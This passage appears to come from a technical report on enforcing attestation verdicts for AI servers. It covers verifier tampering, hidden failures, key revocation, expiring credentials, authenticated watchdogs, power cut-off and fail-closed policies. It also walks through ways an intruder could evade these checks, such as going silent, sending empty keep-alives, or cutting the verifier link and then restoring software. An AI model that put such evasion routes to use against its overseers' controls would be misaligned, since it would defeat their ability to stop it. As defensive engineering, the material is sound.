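An attacker who stops sending reports gains about a minute before the verdict, and the work continues until the enforcement point acts on it. But the window also leaves honest machines little room for delay. If the network loses the 12:01 report, the next one is due at 12:02, exactly when the window closes, so a delay of one second would trigger a FAIL. An operator with an unreliable network might prefer a window of three times the interval, which would tolerate one lost report comfortably but give a silent attacker another minute.

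Regular measurements can also miss a brief change. If an attacker alters the kernel's call table at 12:00:05 and restores it at 12:00:50, the noon and 12:01 hashes will both be correct. A record of events, such as program starts, may still reveal the intrusion. The framework also recommends on-demand checks, in which the relying party requests new evidence, for example after a warning about a new attack. Unannounced checks at random times would make it riskier for an attacker to rely on the gaps between measurements.

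Shorter intervals reduce these gaps but need more computing, and the draft leaves operators to work out how often a server with many GPUs can report. It also says that collecting evidence on industrial control systems must not delay the software that controls the equipment.

### Altered policies and poisoned reference values

The verifier can produce a false pass even if the evidence is genuine, complete and recent. An intruder who gains access to the verifier could delete the rule that debugging must be off. The verifier would then approve a machine with an open debugging port and sign the PASS with its real key. Spina and colleagues warn that a tampered verifier can do this "with full authority".

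As a defence, they recommend hashing the verifier's policy and including the hash in the evidence. This works only if someone other than the verifier checks the hash. In their framework, the verifier judges the software image, which includes this hash, so a tampered verifier could skip the check. Cohere's customers have a better chance of noticing tampering, because each verdict identifies the policy by its hash. On AMD servers, customers can compare that hash with the hash of the published policy file.

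A hash shows which policy somebody loaded, but a verifier with altered code could report the approved hash and apply different rules. The IETF's answer is to have the verifier first attest its own state to the relying party. Intel similarly lets a customer submit a token and get cryptographic proof that every part of the service that issued it ran unmodified inside a TEE. This protects against a rogue operator at the service, but the customer still has to trust Intel's chips and the code that Intel approved for them.

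An attacker can target the reference values instead of the verifier. If the hash of a malicious program gets into the approved list, every server with that program passes, and servers that lack it may start to fail. Separate signing keys limit who can add such a value, but they don't help if an attacker has compromised the system that builds the software. The vendor would then unknowingly compile the malicious program, hash it and sign the hash. Google likewise says that attestation of its own servers can be no better than the infrastructure that produces the software.

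Cohere records its policy releases in Rekor, a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed. The customer's program installs a policy only if its signature is valid and links it to the official release process and the log. An attacker therefore can't give one customer a special policy without leaving a public record. But the log also accepts bad policies, so someone has to read the entries and preferably rebuild the software to check them.

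Publishing reference values and policies also carries a risk. The IETF recommends care over their confidentiality because an attacker can learn from them how a system defends itself. For an AI service with outside customers, publishing is probably still better, since those customers have few other ways to find out that somebody has changed the rules.

### A reporting service that hides failures

In Spina and colleagues' framework, a separate service called the Publisher delivers the verdicts to the relying party. If an attacker controls the Publisher, a correct FAIL may never arrive. The draft lists three defences against this.

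Signatures should prevent the Publisher from forging a PASS, because it forwards results signed inside the TEE and doesn't have the TEE's keys. But the Publisher also signs each message, including the machine's status, with its own key. A relying party that checked only this outer signature would accept a false PASS from a compromised Publisher, so it must also check the verifier's signature on the result.

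With heartbeats, the relying party stops trusting a machine if it receives no signed message within the permitted time. The draft is unclear about who runs the timer. In one passage, the Publisher declares a FAIL when a machine stops sending messages, and in another, the relying party does so when the Publisher stops sending them. A safe design needs the relying party to run a timer, because a compromised Publisher can ignore its own.

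The draft also allows the heartbeat to be a simple "keep-alive" message. A compromised Publisher could send these on schedule while withholding every FAIL, and the timer would never run out. Each heartbeat should instead contain a new verdict signed by the verifier, so that the Publisher can't keep the timer from running out without revealing the machine's current status.

The third defence is to record all verdicts in a public log such as Rekor. If the log has a FAIL for 12:01 and the relying party received a PASS for that time, the mismatch exposes the Publisher. The verifier must write to the log by a route that the Publisher can't block, and the draft doesn't specify one. Someone also has to compare the two records. Unless the relying party does so before it accepts each verdict, the deception will be discovered only after the system should have stopped.

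## How a failed check stops running work

Enforcement points differ in how quickly they act on a FAIL and in how much they leave running.

| Enforcement point | What it withholds | When it takes effect | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-release service | Decryption keys | The next time the system asks for a key | A model whose weights are already in memory |
| Credential issuer | Short-lived proof of identity | When the last credential expires, or earlier if the issuer revokes it | Work that needs no other service |
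| Cluster scheduler | New jobs | At the next job | The current job |
| Network equipment | Traffic | When the new rule takes effect | Computation on data already in the machine |
| GPU ready setting | The GPU's acceptance of requests | At the next request | Possibly a job already on the GPU |
| Authenticated watchdog | Permission to go on without a reset | When the granted time runs out | Any component that the reset doesn't reach |
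| Power | Electricity | Almost at once | Nothing on that machine |

### How a broker releases a model's key

The key-release service in the opening story has a close counterpart in NVIDIA's design for confidential containers, which run inside a confidential virtual machine. There, a remote broker, such as the open-source program Trustee, fills that role. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the broker has to run in a trusted environment, which for the developer in the story would mean somewhere other than the customer's building.

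Red Hat, which distributes its own build of Trustee, describes the exchange in detail:

1. A small client program in the virtual machine contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge and a session identifier.
2. The client collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it all to the broker.
3. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which checks the processor's part itself and sends the GPU's part to NVIDIA.
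4. The attestation service applies one policy to the processor and another to the GPU. It then issues a token that rates each of them in eight areas, such as hardware, configuration and executable programs.
5. The client asks for the key by name and presents its session identifier, which the broker has tied to the token.
6. The broker applies a further policy, which decides whether these ratings are good enough for this key.
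7. If they are, the broker sends the key and the client passes it to the workload.

Under the default policy, every area must be "affirming" for both the processor and the GPU. Otherwise the broker returns an error and the model stays encrypted. However, in Red Hat's sample token, only three areas have a rating in the affirming range, which runs from 2 to 31. The other five, including the file system, are at zero, but the overall status is still "affirming". The policy apparently doesn't assess those five areas, so an operator should check which areas a PASS covers.

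The host could also try to misuse a container after the container has received the key. NVIDIA's design therefore includes an agent inside the virtual machine that blocks any host command that a fixed policy doesn't allow.

The broker releases most keys while the system is starting. Red Hat's examples are a key to check the signature on a container image, a key to decrypt the image, and a key pair for authentication on the network. The broker can't take these keys back if an attacker takes over the server later.

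### When a running model next needs something

Spina and colleagues recommend revoking a workload's keys as soon as any layer returns a FAIL, and write that the workload then "effectively becomes inert". They offer this as implementation guidance and don't report a test of it.

Revoking the key after a failed check often doesn't stop a running language model, because it doesn't erase weights that the server has already decrypted. The model can keep answering prompts as long as it has power and someone can send them. Revocation stops a workload only if the workload must keep getting something that the operator can withhold.

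| Running work | What it next needs from outside | Effect of revoking only the decryption key |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on one server | Users' prompts | None until it restarts |
| A service whose users encrypt their prompts | The key to read new prompts | It stops once users move to a new key |
| An agent that uses online tools | A credential and a network route for each tool | None |
| Training across many servers | Constant exchange of results with the other servers | None until it has to read more encrypted data |
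| Analysis of files already decrypted on the machine | Nothing until it delivers the results | None |

A failed check is more likely to stop running work if the developer designs the service to need keys more often. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation* describes Continuum, an AI service in which only attested machines get the secrets that decrypt users' requests. If a machine later fails attestation, it may still have its copy of the secret, so the operator would have to change the secret and give the new one only to machines that still pass. The failed machine would still have a working model but couldn't read new requests.

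This stops the public service and protects its users, but an intruder inside the virtual machine can still write prompts without encrypting them. To stop that, the operator has to cut off the intruder's access to the machine or clear its memory.

### Credentials that expire

Many programs in a data centre have to prove their identity before another service will deal with them. Spina and colleagues suggest using SPIFFE, a standard for workload credentials, and SPIRE, a program that issues them, to tie these proofs to attestation. A server with a PASS can get and renew credentials. After an ALERT, what happens depends on the operator's policy. After a FAIL, the issuer grants no new credentials and either revokes the existing ones or lets them expire.

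Letting a credential expire, like withholding a key, requires no stop command that an intruder could block, but it takes time. Spina and colleagues recommend that a credential last no more than two or three times the attestation interval. An operator that needs a longer lifetime should document the extra exposure and compensate with closer monitoring or faster revocation.

At the default interval of 60 seconds, a credential that lasts three intervals is valid for 180 seconds. In the worst case, an attacker alters the server just after it passes a check, and the server renews its credential just before a check returns FAIL.

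| Time since the last good check | If the server keeps reporting | If the server goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It passes, and the attacker alters it immediately afterwards. | It passes, and the attacker alters it and blocks its reports. |
| 60 seconds | It renews its credential, then fails the next check. | No report arrives. |
| 120 seconds | It is still using the credential. | It renews its credential, then the dead man's window closes. |
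| 240 seconds | The credential expires. | It is still using the credential. |
| 300 seconds | | The credential expires. |

The general formula is

time to stop = time to detect + credential lifetime + processing time

so the two cases come to 60 + 180 = 240 seconds and 120 + 180 = 300 seconds, plus the time needed to collect the evidence, judge it and deliver the verdict. Often the delay will be shorter. A change is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so detection takes 30 seconds on average if the server keeps reporting.

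An issuer could shorten both worst cases by counting the 180 seconds from the last good check instead of from the renewal. Every credential based on a check at noon would then expire at 12:03, whether the server failed its next check or stopped reporting. Spina and colleagues apply a similar principle in their framework, where signed compliance statements should not stay valid longer than the evidence behind them.

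Active revocation can be even faster, depending on how soon the other services learn of it. The draft gives no measured times, but if the services download a list of revoked credentials every 30 seconds, revocation adds at most about 30 seconds to the detection time.

| Method | Worst case if the server keeps reporting | Worst case if it goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list downloaded every 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 150 seconds |
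| Expiry 180 seconds after the last good check | 180 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Expiry 120 seconds after renewal | 180 seconds | 240 seconds |
| Expiry 180 seconds after renewal | 240 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Expiry one hour after renewal | 61 minutes | 62 minutes |

All these figures exclude processing. Revocation also fails at any service that doesn't receive the list, so an operator needs expiry as a backup.

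Services usually check a credential only when a connection opens, so a server that opens a connection one second before its credential expires may be able to keep using that connection for hours. The figures in the table hold only if the other services close each connection when its credential expires or the issuer revokes the credential.

Four minutes may be fast enough for a server that has started to give poor answers. But an intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could copy a 100-gigabyte weights file in 80 seconds, which is less than any of the worst cases above. An operator who fears theft can't rely on a shutdown alone and has to limit outgoing traffic in advance.

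### New jobs and network routes

A cluster's scheduler can refuse to give work to a machine that fails attestation, as Google's does. If a host transfers a confidential workload to a machine that can't pass attestation, the workload doesn't get its keys there, according to Spina and colleagues.

Refusing new jobs works well when jobs are short. If each job takes ten minutes, a machine that fails its check will be idle within ten minutes. But a training run can take weeks, and refusing new jobs doesn't stop it. The scheduler could order the machine to end the run, but such an order typically goes to software on that machine, which an intruder may control.

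Network equipment can cut off a server in the middle of a job. A load balancer can stop sending requests to a server that fails the check, and a switch or firewall can drop its traffic. The model still occupies the GPU, but it gets no new prompts from outside and can't send anything out. For an AI agent that works through online tools, this stops nearly all its work. In training across many machines, the servers usually have to exchange results at every step, so cutting off one soon halts the healthy ones too.

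The location of the traffic filter determines which attacker it can stop. Spina and colleagues put a filter inside the TEE, where a dishonest host can't change its rules, but an intruder who has taken over the virtual machine's kernel could probably remove it. The intruder can't reach a filter on a separate switch, but whoever runs the network can. A developer who trusts neither the host nor the long-term security of the virtual machine needs both filters.

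The operator should leave one route open for attestation. If the firewall blocks everything, the reports stop as well, and nobody can request new evidence to find out what happened.

### The GPU's ready setting

When a GPU is in confidential mode, NVIDIA requires the user or the control software to set it to a "Ready" state before workloads can use it. Passing attestation doesn't do this automatically. Whenever Continuum prepares a GPU, it resets the GPU, requests evidence and sends the evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service. According to Edgeless Systems, workloads can't use the GPU until that check succeeds.

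A GPU's ready state doesn't persist across reboots, so Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* instructs customers to set it again after each one. If somebody takes a GPU out of the ready state, only rebooting the virtual machine can bring it back.

The setting may not stop work already in progress. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* distinguish the setting's two states only by whether the GPU accepts client requests, and don't specify what happens to a job that is already running. An operator who wants to use the setting as an emergency stop should test it during a long job.

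The setting can also be changed from inside the virtual machine it is supposed to restrain. Google Cloud documents an administrator's command for this, and an intruder with administrator rights could presumably use it to mark a GPU as ready without any attestation. The setting therefore works best at start-up, when a verifier can still confirm that the software that sets it is the approved version.

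### A watchdog that needs signed permission

An ordinary watchdog timer resets a computer that has frozen. Healthy software restarts the countdown at regular intervals, and if it stops doing so, the timer runs out and forces a reset. This doesn't help against an intruder, who can restart the countdown just as easily.

In 2019, Xu, Huber and colleagues proposed an authenticated watchdog that accepts only permission signed by a remote server (the "hub") in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*. Their system, CIDER, is for large groups of small internet-connected devices such as traffic sensors and lift controllers. It is meant to let an owner force any device to run software of the owner's choice within a limited time, even if an attacker controls all the device's firmware. They call this ability "dominance", and it goes beyond attestation, which can identify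 the software on a device but not replace it.

The watchdog works like this:

1. When the device starts, protected boot code sets the countdown and gives the watchdog the hub's public key. Nobody can switch the watchdog off until the next reset.
2. The firmware asks the watchdog for a nonce.
3. The firmware sends the nonce to the hub, together with evidence of which firmware the device started with.
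4. If the hub is satisfied, it signs a "deferral ticket" that contains the nonce and a number of seconds.
5. The firmware passes the ticket to the watchdog, which checks the signature and the nonce and adds the seconds to the countdown.
6. If the countdown reaches zero, the watchdog resets the device, and the boot code checks the firmware again.

The firmware has to cooperate to get a ticket, but an attacker who refuses only makes the reset come sooner. Before handing control to the firmware, the boot code also protects itself by locking its part of the storage with a hardware latch that only a reset can open.

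After a reset, the device needs the hub's approval before it can run its firmware. If the hub refuses, the boot code downloads and installs a replacement. To avoid a delay at every start, the firmware can collect a "boot ticket" in advance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that firmware with a ticket can run again after one more reset, even if the hub has already discovered that it is compromised, and they suggest a shorter countdown to compensate.

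The hub also has to limit the time it grants, because each ticket adds to the time a device has left. If the hub granted ten minutes every minute, a device would have about nine hours in reserve after the first hour, and it could keep running for that long after the hub refused it another ticket.

Xu and colleagues built the system on three boards, which cost about $240, $35 and $15. The watchdog was a separate board connected by two data wires and a reset wire. It ran 200 lines of its own code and 3,600 lines of formally verified cryptographic software. Its chip cost less than $3 in volume, and the team estimated that a simpler version would cost less than $1.

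| Measurement | $240 board | $35 board | $15 board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with a one-minute countdown | 0.28% | 0.32% | 0.64% |
| Slowdown with a five-minute countdown | 0.15% | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Start-up time without CIDER | 0.98 s | 1.25 s | 0.01 s |
| Start-up time with a boot ticket | 1.25 s | 1.73 s | 4.35 s |
| Start-up time without a boot ticket | 6.42 s | 8.61 s | 17.50 s |
| Start-up time with a small firmware update | 15.60 s | 20.80 s | 30.20 s |

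Fetching a deferral ticket took 0.64 seconds on average, though this varied widely with the network and the load on the hub. The researchers also ran ordinary software on each board while it requested a ticket every four hours for a day, and every 15 seconds for short periods, and saw no abnormal behaviour.

These results suggest that frequent permission checks need not slow a computer much, but Xu and colleagues did not test whether the design would work on an AI server. The reset is one obstacle, because their design requires any component that can write to memory on its own, or reset the main processor, to reset at the same time. An AI server has many such components, including its GPUs and network cards. Even on the $35 board, resetting the processor didn't reset the storage chip until the researchers soldered on a wire.

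The watchdog also can't detect an attack. The hub relies on a hash of the firmware taken at start-up, so an attacker who breaks into the running firmware can keep collecting tickets. Xu and colleagues assume that an administrator will find the compromise some other way. On an AI server, runtime attestation could detect the compromise, and the hub could grant 60 seconds at a time, only after a recent PASS.

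They also assume that the hub is secure and that attackers can't touch the device. But in the opening story, the company holds the server and could disconnect the reset wire. Building the timer into the processor would make this harder. Lazarus, a later system described in *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, runs the watchdog in TrustZone, the protected area of an Arm processor. Chips with operating licences, which a later section covers, enforce a similar rule in the AI chip.

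A healthy device also resets if it can't reach the hub for long enough. For devices that can do useful work offline, Xu and colleagues propose a "safe mode", a protected copy of simpler firmware that runs with the network off. A lift, for example, could keep carrying passengers without remote diagnostics. Whether an AI system should have such a mode depends on what it controls.

### Cutting the power

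Turning off a server stops everything on it and clears the weights from its memory, and a TEE doesn't prevent this. Spina and colleagues note that the host can shut down a confidential virtual machine, deny it processing time or drop its network traffic, because confidential computing protects secrecy and integrity but not availability. They treat this as a risk outside their framework, but it is useful for an emergency stop because a cloud provider can switch off a model it can't read.

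Data centres already have the equipment to stop running work remotely. A server's baseboard management controller can cut the power even if an intruder controls the operating system. Xu and colleagues say that the standards for these controllers, IPMI and Redfish, offer something similar to dominance but are unsuitable for small devices, because they need an extra processor, a large amount of trusted software and their own network access. An AI server usually has all three.

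However, remote power control works only if the command arrives, so somebody who blocks the management network can prevent the shutdown. An authenticated watchdog doesn't have this weakness. Another limitation of remote power control is that it belongs to whoever runs the building. The developer in the opening story could ask the customer to switch off the server but couldn't force them to.

The operator should block the key at the key-release service before cutting the server's power, and allow its release only once the flaw that let the intruder in has been fixed. If an intruder enters through a flaw in an approved program and the operator cuts the power without first blocking the key, the restart clears the intruder's changes from memory and every start-up measurement is correct. The service then releases the key, the model loads, and the intruder can return through the same flaw.

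Spina and colleagues recommend replacing a failed system with a new deployment rather than repairing it in place. The replacement has to pass full attestation and can't inherit any permissions from the failed system. They advise automating this process in large fleets, with people involved according to how severe the failure is.

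## Choosing between shutdown, reduced service and continued operation

Any of these enforcement points can act on a failed check, but somebody has to decide beforehand what they should do. The simplest rule is to stop the system whenever a PASS is missing. This works for the server in the opening story, where the customer would lose a few hours of work in a shutdown, but an unnoticed intruder could steal the developer's model. The rule is unsuitable for a system that people or machinery depend on from minute to minute.

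### When "off" is not the safe state

Engineers call this field functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system responding correctly. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants, and ISO 26262 applies it to road vehicles.

A fail-safe design moves to a safe state when a fault occurs. A lift's brake, for example, needs power to stay open, so a power cut clamps it shut and stops the lift. A fail-operational design keeps the essential function going after a fault, because stopping would be dangerous. An aircraft's flight controls must keep working after a fault until the aircraft has landed. IEC 61508 recognises that some equipment is safe only while something controls it. A chemical reactor, for instance, may need hours of cooling after the operators cut off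 its raw material.

Failing closed can be unsafe. An electric lock on a fire exit, for example, should release when the power goes out. In security terms the lock fails open, but it is fail-safe because the people inside can get out. An operator of an AI system has to consider both security and safety, since keeping an intruder out and keeping people unharmed may call for opposite responses.

Functional safety also gives a way to set time limits. The process safety time is the time between a dangerous fault and the accident it would cause if nobody acted. A response is fast enough only if

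time to detect + time to decide + time to act < process safety time

Safety engineers often use a duplicate computer as a backup, which gives good protection against random hardware faults. It works less well against an intruder, because someone who has broken into one server can probably break into an identical one by the same route. A backup for a system that failed attestation should therefore run different software, or at least a version without the flaw that let the intruder in.

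### Five inputs to the decision

An enforcement point can face five situations.

| Input | What it establishes | Possible causes | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid PASS | The machine matched the approved state at its last check. | Normal operation | Continue |
| ALERT | Genuine evidence shows unusual behaviour. | An intrusion, or a legitimate but rare task | Restrict the system and request an immediate check |
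| Valid FAIL | Genuine evidence shows an unapproved state. | An intrusion, a faulty update or a missing reference value | Stop |
| No evidence | The verifier works but has received nothing from the machine. | A crash, a broken connection or an intruder blocking the reports | Pause |
| Verifier unreachable | Nothing new about any machine | An outage, a network fault or an attack on the verifier | Continue briefly with restrictions |

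Simple designs treat the last three alike. In the framework by Spina and colleagues, a machine loses its trusted status if either it or the Publisher goes silent, which is a sound defence against an intruder who blocks reports. However, the framework also recommends redeploying a machine after a FAIL, so a three-minute network fault could in principle force an operator to redeploy a whole fleet.

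To tell whether the machine has stopped sending evidence or the verifier is unreachable, the enforcement point can send the verifier a nonce and ask about the machine. A signed reply that no evidence has arrived since 12:01 proves that the verifier is working. If no reply comes, the verifier is unreachable. An unsigned error message proves neither, because anyone on the network could have sent it.

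A FAIL also needs a signature and proof of freshness. Otherwise an attacker could shut down a healthy system by forging a FAIL or resending an old one. Evidence with an invalid signature probably belongs under "no evidence", because anyone who can send messages in the server's name could produce it.

### Four states and the moves between them

Four states are enough for most systems. In the normal state, the system has all its permissions. In the restricted state, it works with fewer. A paused system does no work but keeps what it needs to resume, and a stopped system has no keys, credentials or network route and can't resume by itself.

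The table below gives one workable set of rules for a system that reports every 60 seconds. The time limits are examples, and each operator would have to choose its own.

| Move | Trigger | Action | Time limit | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to restricted | ALERT | Withdraw access to tools; request an immediate check | 15 minutes | A new PASS, and a person has explained the ALERT |
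| Normal to restricted | Verifier unreachable | Withdraw access to tools; accept no sensitive new work | 10 minutes from the last PASS | A new PASS |
| Normal or restricted to paused | No evidence for 120 seconds | Hold all work; cut outside connections except the route for attestation | 30 minutes | A complete new attestation that ends in a PASS |
| Restricted to paused | The time limit runs out | The same | 30 minutes | The same, and a person has explained any ALERT |
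| Paused to stopped | The time limit runs out | Withhold keys and credentials; cut the power if necessary | None | Authorised recovery |
| Any state to stopped | Valid FAIL | The same | None | Authorised recovery |
| Stopped to normal | An authorised person approves the recovery | Start the replacement or recovered machine | None | Not applicable |

If two triggers apply at once, the system follows the stricter one. For example, a server that fails a check and then loses contact with the verifier stays stopped.

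The enforcement point has to run the timers, because an intruder could reset a timer on the server. It should also limit the total time a system may spend without a verdict each day, say to 30 minutes. Otherwise, an intruder who can cut the link to the verifier could do so for nine minutes, restore the original software, collect a PASS and start again.

A paused server may still hold the decrypted weights in memory. Cutting its outside connections makes theft harder, but a pause gives little protection if the operator is the one trying to steal the weights. A developer who fears this would want the server shut down.

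### A chatbot, a training run and an industrial plant

The same inputs call for different actions in different systems.

| Input | Public chatbot | Training run | Model advising a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | Withdraw tools and send new users to other servers | Cut outside connections and mark new saved copies as unverified | Require a person to approve each recommendation |
| Valid FAIL | Stop the server | Stop the failed server and pause the others | Ignore the model and switch to a simpler controller |
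| No evidence | Move the users to other servers and pause this one | Pause every server | Switch to the simpler controller |
| Verifier unreachable | Continue without tools for 10 minutes | Continue for up to an hour without outside connections | Require approval for a few minutes, then switch |

A large public chatbot runs on many interchangeable servers, so stopping one has little effect on service. If 40 servers are each working at 70% of capacity, losing one raises the load on the rest to about 72%. The operator can therefore respond strictly to a FAIL or silence from a single machine.

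An unreachable verifier, by contrast, affects all 40 servers at once. Failing closed would take the whole service offline, so a short grace period may be better if the chatbot only answers general questions. If users send it medical records, they may prefer no answer to one from a server that nobody can check. Their own software can refuse the connection even if the operator keeps the service running.

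Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data needed to resume the run. If a run uses 8,000 GPUs and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, an abrupt stop loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,000 GPU-hours. If the run can save a checkpoint before it pauses, it loses almost no work, but each hour of the pause still wastes 8,000 GPU-hours.

After a FAIL, the run should resume from the latest verified checkpoint. A checkpoint should count as verified only once every server has passed a check made after the save. Suppose a server passes at 12:29:00, the run saves a checkpoint at 12:29:30, and the server fails at 12:30:00. An intruder may have altered that server's results before the save, and because training mixes the results of all servers at every step, the whole checkpoint is suspect. The run should go back to the previous checkpoint, from 11:59:30,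 and lose half an hour of training.

If the only problem is that the verifier is unreachable, a training run can have a longer grace period than a chatbot, because its model isn't serving users yet. The operator should keep outside connections closed during that time and treat new checkpoints as unverified. This reasoning assumes that the operator is honest. If attestation is meant to stop the operator from training a forbidden model, any grace period gives the operator more time to train it.

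Suppose a model at an industrial plant recommends a new target temperature for a chemical reactor every five minutes. A separate controller reads the sensors, calculates the adjustment needed and changes the heating many times a second. This repeating cycle is called a control loop.

Spina and colleagues expect attestation to be useful where office networks meet industrial ones, for example on gateways, databases of process readings and computers that supervise controllers. In one attack they consider, an intruder changes target values or disables safety interlocks. Their behavioural checks could detect unexpected connections to controllers or unusual patterns of commands, but might miss a harmful target value within the usual range. The plant therefore needs fixed temperature and pressure limits in a safety system that neither the model nor its server can change.

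The draft asks operators to match the attestation interval to the period of the control loop. It argues that an interval shorter than one cycle adds no security and could disturb software that has to run on time. A much longer interval lets safety-critical software run for longer on old evidence. Operators should collect evidence outside the time reserved for control tasks, or collect it more slowly, and they should publish their timing limits and their reasons for the chosen interval.

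Attestation can't protect a fast control loop by itself. If the loop repeats every tenth of a second, a server could send 600 commands between two checks a minute apart, and fully checking an AI server every tenth of a second is probably impractical. It is better to leave the fast loop to a simple controller and use the model only for slower decisions.

For slower decisions, matching the attestation interval to the control loop can make detection too slow. Suppose a bad target would overheat the reactor in eight minutes, and switching to the simpler controller takes 30 seconds. The recommended dead man's window is twice the attestation interval.

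| Attestation interval | Worst-case detection if the server goes silent | Detection plus switching | Within eight minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Yes |
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 4.5 minutes | Yes |
| 5 minutes, matching the loop | 10 minutes | 10.5 minutes | No |

The claim that shorter intervals add no security is therefore too general. It may hold if the plant checks the server just before accepting each new target. Otherwise, the process safety time should set the upper limit on the interval, and the needs of the control software should set the lower one. The claim also doesn't hold for data theft, because an intruder can copy data between control cycles.

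When the model's server fails, the controller also needs a safe target. It could return to a conservative value that the plant's engineers approved in advance, since the intruder may have chosen the latest target. The controller would hold the approved value while a person decides whether to continue or shut the reactor down slowly. This makes the plant fail-operational even though its AI server stops at once.

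### Degraded modes

A degraded mode keeps part of a service going. Four modes are particularly useful for AI systems.

| Mode | What it limits | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No access to tools | Actions in other systems, such as sending email or changing files | Harmful answers, and the prompts users type |
| Lower rate limits | The number of answers or actions | Each answer that still gets through |
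| A smaller model on a separately attested machine | Further use of the suspect machine | Mistakes by the less capable model, and flaws that both machines share |
| Human approval | Actions that a person can judge | Data on the suspect machine, and mistakes by the person |

Lower rate limits only slow the harm. Cutting a server from 100 answers a minute to five reduces its output over 15 minutes from 1,500 answers to 75, but one answer may be enough to reveal a password. Human approval is limited by the reviewer's time, as a person who receives 200 requests an hour has 18 seconds for each. Approval works well for a plant with 12 recommendations an hour, provided the reviewer has independent sensor readings and isn't relying on the model's account of them.

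After a FAIL, switching to the smaller model is the only clearly suitable reduced mode, because it stops using the failed machine. The other three modes keep the original model running on that machine, so an intruder could still read prompts or copy weights. They are better suited to an ALERT or an unreachable verifier. The smaller model's machine needs its own PASS and its own keys, and the operator should test beforehand whether the model can do the work well enough.

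A machine that has failed attestation can't be trusted to restrict itself or switch itself off. An intruder who controls the software could leave a "restricted mode" setting on but bypass it, and the next check may not reveal this. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their checks of the kernel and of behaviour don't detect an attack that only alters data in memory, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator.

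The same principle applies to firmware. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires firmware to treat information from software on the main processor as untrusted. Software running under the operating system must also be unable to interfere with the roots of trust.

A separate gateway should enforce reduced service on an AI server by blocking tools, limiting the number of requests or holding actions for approval. The server can also restrict itself, which may be faster after an accidental fault, but the operator shouldn't rely on this or treat the server's report that it has entered restricted mode as evidence that it has.

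### Failing closed or allowing a grace period

The argument for failing closed is that an intruder would try to suppress the evidence. If a system keeps working without a verdict, an intruder can simply block the verdict, which is easier than forging one. Failing closed also gives operators a strong reason to keep the verifier reliable.

The argument for a grace period is that most interruptions probably have ordinary causes, and a sudden stop can itself do harm. Without one, the verifier also becomes an attractive target, because someone who knocks it offline can immediately stop every machine that depends on it. And if attestation repeatedly shuts down healthy systems, staff may be tempted to disable it.

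A grace period gives an attacker who can block evidence that much time to act. In ten minutes, an attacker with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 750 gigabytes. The enforcement point should count the grace period from the last PASS, because counting from when it notices the interruption would give the attacker extra time.

An intruder on one server can stop that server's reports but usually can't cut the enforcement point off from the verifier. An operator can therefore allow a grace period for a verifier outage but almost none for a server that stops reporting. The company in the opening story controls the building's network and could cut either connection, which is another reason for the developer to keep both the verifier and the key-release service elsewhere.

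| Fail closed if | Allow a grace period if |
|---|---|
| The likely attacker can block evidence. | The enforcement point can tell an outage from a silent machine. |
| Harm would be quick or irreversible, such as stolen weights. | Harm would be slow, or somebody could undo it. |
| Another machine can take over. | A sudden stop would endanger people or destroy much work. |
| Nobody can restrict the system from outside. | A gateway outside the machine can restrict it at once. |

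A system may meet conditions in both columns. Suppose six short verifier outages a year would each cost an operator $50,000 if its service failed closed. A ten-minute grace period would then save $300,000 a year. If the weights are worth $100 million, the grace period is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. Nobody can estimate such a small chance with much confidence. The operator would do better to limit outgoing traffic permanently, so that the weights can't be copied in ten minutes, and then allow the grace period.

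Letting a system run indefinitely without a verdict is hard to justify, because an attacker could then avoid the check by blocking evidence. Even a system that must not stop suddenly can have a deadline by which a person or a simpler system takes over. A FAIL should get no grace period. If a plant needs two minutes to switch controllers after a FAIL, other equipment should run it during that time, with the safety limits still in force.

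### Who may clear a FAIL

A FAIL should latch, meaning it stays in force until an authorised person clears it, even if the machine would pass again. Protection systems in industrial plants often work this way. Without a latch, an intruder who noticed the shutdown could restore the original files and wait for the next PASS.

In Spina and colleagues' design, a FAIL immediately cancels all of a machine's unexpired compliance statements. But a restart begins a new session, so restarting the machine could erase the record of the FAIL if that record belongs to the old session. The verifier or key-release service should therefore keep the record and attach it to something that survives a restart, such as the chip's identity for a firmware failure or the deployment's identity for a failure inside a virtual machine.

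The person who clears a FAIL should not be the one who caused it or the one who benefits most from ignoring it. If a customer owns the machine and a developer owns the model, the developer should have to approve releasing the key. Within one company, requiring a second person's signature would stop a dishonest administrator acting alone from altering a server and then declaring it repaired.

In the draft, Regenscheid describes two ways to authorise recovery. An administrator can use credentials remotely, or a person can prove physical presence by pressing a button or setting a switch on the machine. A remote console doesn't count as physical presence, because the method is meant to require something malicious software can't imitate. Regenscheid warns that physical presence is unsuitable where physical security is weak. In the opening story, pressing a button would prove only that somebody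 in the customer's building wants the server back in service.

### Replacing the software and restoring the firmware

Spina and colleagues advise, with good reason, redeploying a system that fails a check rather than repairing it in place. A failed check shows at least one unapproved change, but an intruder may have made others that the checks don't cover. The repair tools would also run on the compromised system. A new deployment starts from approved files.

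Redeployment replaces a virtual machine but not the hardware and firmware beneath it. OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency* explains that attackers target firmware because it runs below the operating system, where a persistent threat can evade the usual security measures. If the firmware has failed, the operator should redeploy the workload on another machine and recover the first machine's firmware separately.

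The draft by Regenscheid sets out what a device needs to recover its firmware. It applies to the main processor and to other devices such as GPUs, network controllers and management controllers. A device that can't recover its own firmware may rely on another device to do it.

| What the draft asks for | Strength |
|---|---|
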